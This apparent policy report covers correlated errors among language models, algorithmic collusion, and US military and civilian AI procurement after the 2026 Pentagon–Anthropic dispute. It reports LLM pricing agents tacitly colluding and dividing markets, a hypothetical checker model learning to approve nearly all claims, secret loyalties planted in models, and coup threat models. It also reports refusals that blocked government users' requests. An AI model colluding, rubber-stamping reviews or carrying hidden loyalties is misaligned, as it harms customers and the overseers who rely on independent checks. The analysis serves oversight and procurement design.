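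*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59 when they estimated unknown quantities, so thirty estimates were only as informative as about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote cannot identify which one. A buyer may not know in advance which model is best, so the vote could still beat a poor choice.

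Results for computer code are somewhat better. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five captured 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while groups built from a single model captured less than 30%. Using several models therefore helped, though reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

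### Difficulty or monoculture

Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. A high correlation between models' errors does not prove monoculture, as the best-known study of forecasting shows. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

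That conclusion is too strong. All three errors are measured against the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts had nothing in common. Suppose one forecaster always answers 50% and another always answers 60%. Both are too high when the event doesn't happen and too low when it does, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither forecaster knows anything about the questions.

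Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed data from the leaderboard study, which Garg had also worked on. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then tested whether models agreed more than these estimates would predict. On the leaderboard that had 71 models in the original study, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the larger leaderboard, some excess correlation remained, and the models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had built them.

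This correction can also hide a real monoculture, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They cannot say which explanation is right for the smaller leaderboard, and they recommend testing a diverse set of models against several reasonable baselines.

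The dispute matters less than it seems to for a ministry that wants to catch forgeries. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, difficulty causes joint failure, and correcting for it in the statistics does not stop a difficult forgery from deceiving both models. Knight and Leveson wrote of programs failing on the same input that "it merely matters that they do". But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the forgeries are hard to detect, a model from a third developer will not help much, and the ministry needs better evidence, such as a call to the office that issued the certificate. If both models learned the same mistake in training, a differently trained model might correct it.

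### Causes and remedies

Developers train on much of the same public internet, so their models can learn the same errors. They also use similar designs and similar methods for training models to be helpful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies adapt common base models, train models on the outputs of other models, and evaluate their models with the same tests. It therefore treats the fact that two models come from different developers as weak evidence that they are independent, and recommends measuring the correlation between them again whenever either one changes.

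Human reviewers are not entirely independent of the models either, since people wrote most of the models' training data. Before ChatGPT was released, the human forecasters in Spiro's data tended to err on the same topics as the models did later. This comparison covers only five topics, and the human forecasts were much more accurate overall.

Two models can also fail together if they share cloud services or chips, because one power cut or one intruder can affect both, no matter how differently their developers trained them.

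*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically when developers could reduce shared errors. Suppose a simple model that approves or refuses benefits has a 10% chance, depending on which records it learned from, of wrongly refusing people with a rare kind of work history. Two models trained on the same records may both refuse such a person. If each model learned from its own independent set of records, the chance that both would refuse is 1% (0.1²), and the chance that three such models would all refuse is 0.1%.

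Sometimes only more data will help. If the shared records contain nobody with that work history, every model the office trains on them may refuse such people. In other cases the error comes from random choices made during training, and training again on the same records can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does when the training method is stable, meaning that the same random choices usually produce the same model even from a different sample of records. Their results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers and do not show how well retraining would work for Claude or GPT. A government cannot give each developer different internet data, but it could have them adapt their models on different sets of past cases.

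Choosing models for their diversity has had modest results so far. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and one from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The most useful second opinion came from pairing a model that often declined to give a verdict with one that seldom did. The paper's findings rest on six arrangements and two different judges, but they suggest that a ministry should test pairs of models on its own past cases before assuming that models from different companies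 will make different errors.

### Wrong answers and wrong aims

All these studies use tasks with known correct answers. They measure whether models make the same mistakes, not whether models are misaligned in the same way. A correlation of 0.46 on exam questions therefore does not estimate the chance that two developers' models would turn against a government together.

The correlation could be much lower for secret loyalties, because someone who plants one at one company normally has no access to a rival's training. The exceptions are an intruder who breaks into both companies and a rival that trains its model on the disloyal model's outputs, which might copy some of the loyalty. Using a different developer hardly reduced unintentional errors in the table above, but it could be the main protection against a secret loyalty, because a dishonest executive can get access to every model their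 own company makes.

Unintended misalignment could be more strongly correlated, because it may come from training methods that the leading developers share. The experiments that followed the UK AI Security Institute's July incident found similar misconduct in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but they used only one kind of test, and too few developers took part to estimate a correlation.

Even an unlikely common cause would remove much of partition's advantage. In the earlier example with three independent developers, losing every function was 400 times less likely under partition than with one model everywhere. Suppose instead that one percentage point of each developer's 5% chance of being compromised came from something that affected all three at once, such as poisoned data on the public internet. The chance of losing every function under partition would then be about 1%, only five times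 lower than with one model everywhere.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Models can also work together against a government's interests when none of them is faulty or disloyal. The best evidence comes from economists, who worry that pricing software might learn to collude. Economists say firms collude when each keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, and to raise them again once the dispute is over.

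*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each program kept a table with a score for every possible price under every combination of the firms' recent prices. It usually chose the price with the best score but sometimes tried another at random. After each round, it adjusted that price's score based on the profit it had made and its estimated future profit. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to cooperate.

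They nevertheless learned to charge well above the competitive price and only somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as more firms joined but was still substantial with three or four.

Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, and a competitor could easily exploit them. High prices can also result from bad learning. In an older experiment, programs that had no memory of past rounds, and so could not punish anyone, also kept prices high. Calvano and colleagues call this "collusion by mistake" and looked for retaliation to rule it out.

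Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the same question in financial trading in 2024. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), Dou and colleagues showed that speculators who adopt Q-learning programs can sustain profits above the competitive level. The extra profit would come at other investors' expense. These programs also learn by trial and error, so the doubts about slow learning probably apply to them too.

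Language models are already trained, which removes most of that delay. Fish and colleagues gave each simulated firm a language model and plain-language instructions to maximise long-term profit. After each round, the models received everyone's prices and their own sales. The instructions did not suggest colluding or retaliating, and the models were not told that their competitor was a machine. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of the study, the result also holds for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent.

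Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects. Profits came close to those of a monopoly when the instructions repeated that long-term profit was what mattered. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more. To find out why, Fish and colleagues paused the simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed it. Prices rose substantially, so worry about price wars was at least part of the cause.

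Language models can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products did this without being told to cooperate or communicating directly.

### Different models in one market

The evidence is divided on whether using models from different developers prevents collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested markets of more than two firms whose pricing agents ran on different developers' models, and found that mixing the models did not in itself reduce collusion. A single participant could determine how high prices went. The firm that raised prices was not always the one that profited, which would make it hard for a regulator to decide whom to hold responsible.

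*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) is more sceptical. Real firms use models of differing ability, write private prompts, update their systems at different times and see different data, and any of these differences could disrupt tacit collusion. Data from real markets cannot yet settle the question, because firms have only recently begun letting language models set prices.

The most direct danger for a government is in its own purchasing. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the best bid wins and the winner pays what it bid. AI agents bidding for public contracts might learn to keep their offers favourable to themselves, whichever developer supplies the government.

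It is less clear that an army's AI and a tax office's AI would collude in this way, since the two institutions have no common customer to overcharge. The simulated firms had a shared gain to protect, met repeatedly, and could see each other's prices.

A model that proposes payments and a model that checks them are closer to the simulated firms. Suppose a ministry scores both on how many claims they complete each day. Every rejection lowers both scores, so a checker that learns from its scores might come to approve almost everything, even if it comes from a different developer and has no hidden loyalty. None of these experiments tested this arrangement. The ministry could easily remove the shared incentive by instead scoring the checker on whether it catches known forgeries mixed in with real claims.

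## How does the US military buy frontier AI, and what did relying on one model cost?

The US Department of Defense signed contracts with four AI developers in July 2025, but its classified networks still depended on one model, Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Moving the work to other models took more than six months. The department has now diversified by using several developers for the same military work, but none of its purchases amounts to partition.

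### From one cloud to several

The department had already run into trouble by choosing a single supplier. In October 2019 it picked Microsoft as the only provider for JEDI, a contract to supply cloud computing to the whole military. Amazon, the losing bidder, sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The department cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it with a contract under which four companies compete for individual orders. A company that loses one order can bid for the next, so it has less reason to go to court.

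The first large purchases of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) were also from four companies. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards for developing AI agents for military work.

| Contract | Suppliers | Most the department could spend |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI (2019) | Microsoft | $10 billion |
| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (2022) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion in total |
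| Frontier AI awards (2025) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | $200 million each |

The AI awards total at most $800 million, less than a tenth of either cloud contract. But these sums are a poor measure of how much the military depends on a model, because it also gets models through other companies' products. CDAO said staff could already use AI models built into the Maven Smart System and other data platforms.

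### One model on the classified networks

Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks and for a time the only one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the department, describes its adoption. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after the department vetted it for 18 months.

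If vetting always took that long, a department that lost its only model could wait a year and a half for another. The department got replacements much faster in 2026, but some of the replacement companies may have started vetting before the dispute.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, he said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors. The four awards of July 2025 had not prevented this reliance. A contract with a second developer is of little use on a classified network until that developer's model is running there.

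### The dispute

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. The department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

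On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, defends such a clause in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that operations become uncertain when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

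The two sides also disagreed about one operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had confirmed to the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

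On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

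Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the same time, and in May the department reached agreements with other AI firms.

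The order also affected civilian work. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within about a week, although the dispute was over weapons and surveillance. Separating AI systems by function should prevent this kind of spillover, but it would not have stopped a president from ordering every agency to drop the same company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws that use similar names for the risk but define it differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

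| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
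| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She called the evidence slim because the department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum from Michael. She also found the memorandum hard to reconcile with the department's conduct. On 4 March, two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but she objected to the wider penalties. She blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

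In April, the Washington judges had already refused to suspend the other designation while they considered it. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held in September that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that backed Anthropic, the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse to do, so on this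 reading it could deny the military a function, even if it had good reasons.

Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off, which Judge Lin had found undisputed. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. But the company trains every new version, and the majority held that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months.

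The majority was right that an old copy of a model gives only temporary protection. A developer's power over an army comes mainly from the next version, which the army will want because its rivals' AI is improving too. But this is true of every developer, and in the California case the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding Anthropic therefore removed one company's objections but left the department exposed to changes in the replacement models. Having a second model already in use would protect it better against such changes, because it could delay a doubtful upgrade to one model and work with the other.

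The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had punished it for its opinions. It found that the company lost its place because it refused a contract term the department considered essential.

### The dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Bot Mutiny summarises her opinion, in which she argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", point to deliberate and deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

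This warning matters for proposals to use several suppliers as a check on the government. Forethought wanted contracts that let AI companies veto particularly dangerous uses. A company can still turn down a contract, but under the majority's reading, it can lose its other military work if it enforces a limit on a product already in use. More suppliers would then give the government more choice without making any supplier more willing to refuse. The majority's reading does protect the military from discovering during an operation that a supplier has set a limit nobody planned for, but the department could have got much of that protection by ending the contract and moving to another developer, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

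On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that it had less chance to defend itself than the courts require for suspected foreign terrorist organisations. The case was still open in mid-November. Samuel Morse, writing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

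### What Claude's restrictions stopped

The D.C. Circuit majority thought Claude might fail the military because of the uncertainty after the operation abroad and because Claude's restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority described these restrictions as part of the model, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles in other cases.

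According to the California ruling, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result or thought Claude's limits were malicious.

These refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, the version the military used. The commercial version has three kinds of protection, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains how they differ in the military version.

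| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Can make the model refuse | Can make the model refuse |
| Monitoring during use | Can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract | A contract with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |

Only training could therefore make Claude Gov stop mid-task. The two disputed prohibitions were in the contract, so the department could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. The majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" applies to the training, which the "all lawful uses" clause would not by itself have changed. Other developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. The best way to find out whether a model will refuse military work is to test it on that work. Judge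 Lin found that the department and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before approving it.

### The cost of leaving

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems by 1 September, 180 days later. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department had therefore missed its deadline, although the secretary had made the move a priority.

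Michael did not say what the 90% measured. It could be a share of systems, users or computing, and the last tenth may be the hardest to move. He also gave no financial cost. In a single announcement, the department called Anthropic an immediate threat to national security and required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is the clearest sign of how much the department depended on the model.

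Maven seems to have moved faster than the rest. Michael said all the work on Palantir's platforms had moved "months ago". One likely reason is that an integrator's platform lets an army replace the model while keeping the data connections and screens its staff know. The department may also have started with its most important system.

A hypothetical example shows how much time a spare model could save. Suppose an agency uses one model for 300 tasks and has ten teams that each need a week to adapt and test one task on a new model. Moving all 300 tasks would take 30 weeks. If the agency had already tested a second model on its 50 most important tasks, it could switch those on the first day and the other 250 over 25 weeks. Preparing the spare would take 50 team-weeks, plus more work whenever either model changed.

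Opinions differ on whether the replacements are good enough. Michael said the move had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the department's side of the dispute, so he had reason to praise the result. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude if users were judging newer versions of ChatGPT against the version of Claude they had before the ban.

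A US official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was much less satisfied. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed features missing from GenAI.mil. The portal could not connect to the official's inbox or to other software, and the official could not build agents with it. Adding Claude to the same portal would not have fixed any of this, so the complaint is weak evidence about the quality of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok.

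The government's own conduct is stronger evidence that Anthropic was hard to replace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered first for defending computer systems. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around that time, which suggests that the department had not fully replaced Anthropic.

### Several developers on the same terms

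On 31 August the department added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The models may handle sensitive but not classified information there. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "vendor lock", which is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly or slow to leave.

Michael argued for using several models mainly because the best model changes from month to month and different missions suit different models. Having several suppliers also strengthens the department's bargaining position. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns and "would never hold any veto power".

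Both aims are reasonable for a buyer, but they differ from Forethought's aim of keeping one developer's disloyal models from controlling enough weapons for a coup. GenAI.mil and Maven let staff choose between models, but if every targeting team chose the fastest one, the military would again depend on one developer.

The department's approach also leaves several other levels shared.

| Level | Before the dispute | In September 2026 |
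|---|---|---|
| Developers on classified networks | Anthropic | Several, including OpenAI and xAI, with about 10% of the work still to move off Anthropic on 10 September |
| Integrator of Maven | Palantir | Palantir |
| Terms the department requires | "Any lawful use" in all AI contracts from January | The same |
| Official who gives the orders | The secretary, under the president | The same |

Changing the model does not reduce the department's dependence on Palantir. A serious fault in Maven could give all the models the same false information at once, and a model from a second developer could not then reliably catch the error.

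Uniform terms matter more if the danger comes from a leader than if it comes from a developer. The executive first judges which uses are lawful, and courts may take months to review that judgement, as they did in the two Anthropic cases. If every developer has agreed to any lawful use, none of their contracts limits a president who relies on a doubtful legal opinion. Anthropic's two prohibitions would have been a small obstacle at best, since the company could not see how the military used Claude. But an order for a prohibited use would still have breached the contract, and officials who objected could have cited the breach.

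Partition would require the department to use developers that serve no civilian function, which it has not tried to do. OpenAI, for instance, sells to both military and civilian agencies, and a commercial-first policy favours companies with many other customers.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. It would require the Defense Department to hold a competition when it buys cloud computing or foundation models from the largest suppliers. It would also protect the government's rights over its own data, favour systems that work with several suppliers, and require reports to Congress on competition. The bill had not become a separate law when Congress completed the fiscal 2026 defence act a year later.

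Such a law would make it easier to leave a supplier, especially if the department could take its data with it. It would not have guaranteed a second model on the classified networks, because a fair competition can still end with one winner. The department had four developers under contract in 2025 but still depended on one. A rule to prevent that dependence would have to require a second model that the department has already approved and tested for the same work.

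The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, deals with AI mainly through security and testing. It requires the department to form a team to assess AI models and to write security requirements for the companies that supply them. These measures could help the department find a faulty model, but they do not limit how much work one developer may do. If Congress sets such a limit, it will most likely do so in an annual defence act, such as the one for fiscal 2027, because it passes one every year and often attaches smaller bills to it.

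Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that relies on reporting. Reporting doesn't restrict purchases, but it could reveal dependence on a single model early if the reports named the model inside each product. A list of contractors would not be enough, because Claude reached the military largely through other companies' platforms.

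## How do civilian agencies buy AI, and do the same firms serve every function?

US civilian agencies buy much of their AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government. GSA wants agencies to be able to choose from several developers and to stop using any of them. This supports diversification, but it also brings the same few companies into almost every agency, including companies that already supply the military and banks.

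### Discounts for the whole government

OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating one discount that every agency can use. In 2025 developers offered their models through it for almost nothing, and three of the best-known offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI was the first to agree new terms (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Anthropic kept its old price for another month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026) and then announced a new deal (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). Google has only extended its old offer, most recently in November (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

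| Developer | Old price | Current terms | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half price for usage, no platform fee, no minimum spend | 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off usage, no minimum spend | None in Anthropic's announcement |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | The same price, extended twice | 28 February 2027 |

Anthropic got its new deal with the General Services Administration (GSA) while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Wilkinson (2026) says in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the company's relations with officials elsewhere in the government appear solid.

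GSA puts OneGov's savings at nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 per employee. GSA presumably measured these savings against list prices, which many agencies might never have paid.

The old prices encouraged agencies to build their work around products that would later cost more. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals charge by the token, a fragment of text, so an agency pays for what it uses and can keep a backup model more cheaply. OpenAI, for example, is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. An agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $150,000 a month in licences, whether or not anyone used ChatGPT. It can now keep ChatGPT as a backup to Claude or Gemini and pay only for testing it.

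Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner finds usage-based costs hard to predict, and that its competitor Forrester warns that a few heavy users can run up a large share of the bill. An agency with a fixed budget might respond by moving everybody to the cheapest model.

### A shared platform

Even when a product is discounted, an agency normally has to test it and approve its security before staff can use it. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 to do much of this work once for all agencies. The platform gives them access to models from several developers. It was free at first, but since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, as Bracken reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026).

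Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's technical design for AI, argued that USAi is worth the money because it saves agencies months of approvals. He also wanted to end separate pilots in which many agencies solve the same problem in different ways.

That pattern is wasteful, but it gives some protection. If ten agencies test a model separately, one may notice a fault that the others missed, whereas a fault that GSA's tests miss reaches every agency relying on them. USAi makes it easier to change developers, but it also adds a platform that many agencies share, and an outage there could cut off every model on it at once.

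### The budget office memos

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general policy in two April 2025 memos, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) explain both memos in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*.

Memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to consider who their suppliers are, whether they can move their data, and whether products will keep working together, so as to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It calls for contract terms that help an agency move its data and models to another supplier. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

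M-25-21 creates a category of "high-impact AI" for uses that could affect people's rights or safety, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. Agencies must test these systems before using them and ensure that people can oversee them. The memo also encourages agencies to share the code and models they develop. Sharing saves money but also spreads any faults to the agencies that reuse them.

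Neither memo limits how many functions one developer may serve. They address vendor lock-in, but an agency that is free to leave OpenAI may still be using the same model as the army. The memos also exempt national security systems, so their rules do not require a tax office to consider what the military has bought.

### The acquisition clause

GSA turned part of this policy into a contract clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, although the formal rulemaking is still to come. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause covers purchases in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract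 Clause* (2026).

For an agency that wants to change models, the most useful part of the clause covers replacements. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that an agency cannot tell from advance notice of a model's retirement whether the successor can do its work.

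Thirty days is short for a large agency. At one task per team each week, the ten teams in the earlier example could test only about 43 of their agency's 300 tasks in that time. The agency would have to choose the most important tasks in advance or automate the tests. Developers may give more notice than the minimum, as Anthropic did when it announced the retirement of one of its Claude models 61 days ahead.

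The protection is weaker when an agency buys through an integrator, which cannot keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. If another company decides when to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

The clause also requires contractors to report changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or make its answers less truthful, within seven days of identifying them. The agency may therefore learn of a change only after the model has been making worse decisions for some time. The agency can run automated tests on the system its own staff use, which is better than testing a demonstration copy. But the UK experiments on Mythos 5 showed that a model's answers can reveal little about how it behaves on a long task.

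For AI agents, contractors must provide a summary of recorded steps, including which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved. These summaries could show whether two supposedly separate systems called the same model. Some commenters on an earlier GSA draft objected that summaries could give a false sense of security and asked for access to the full reasoning records, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

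That draft, from June 2026, required contractors to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and to document the software connections for doing so. GSA changed many terms before October, so an agency should check that the contract it signs contains this right. The final clause requires contractors to delete government data and any model weights they have adapted for the agency when a contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects the records, but an agency that forgets to move its adapted model first would have to adapt another one from scratch.

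Leaving a contract can also cost the government money. If it ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order, the government would have to pay any removal costs above $500,000.

The clause lets the government suspend any model at any time. Officials could use this power to contain a misaligned model quickly, but it also gives them leverage over every supplier. The government may also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what this meant and worried that officials could use it to reject a supplier whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final version leaves less room for political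 abuse than the drafts did (Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). Using several developers offers little protection against this pressure because they all sign the same clause.

### Seven suppliers across three functions

The table gives one contract or customer for each supplier and function. The financial column includes private banks and exchanges as well as public bodies. Most entries are based on announcements by the buyer or the supplier.

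| Supplier | Military | Financial | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon award for AI agents, up to $200 million (2025) | Work for the US Treasury (2025) | OneGov deal for ChatGPT (2026) |
| Google | Pentagon award, up to $200 million (2025) | Cloud for the exchange operator CME Group (2021) | OneGov deal for Gemini (extended 2026) |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Pentagon award, up to $200 million (2025) | No separate contract identified | OneGov deal for Grok (2025) |
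| Anthropic | Pentagon award, up to $200 million (2025), before the dispute | Client emails at Barclays (2026) | OneGov deal for Claude (2026) |
| Microsoft | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (2022) | Cloud for the London Stock Exchange Group (2022) | OneGov deal for Microsoft 365 and Copilot (2025) |
| Amazon | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (2022) | Cloud for the Nasdaq exchange (2021) | OneGov deal for cloud services (2025) |
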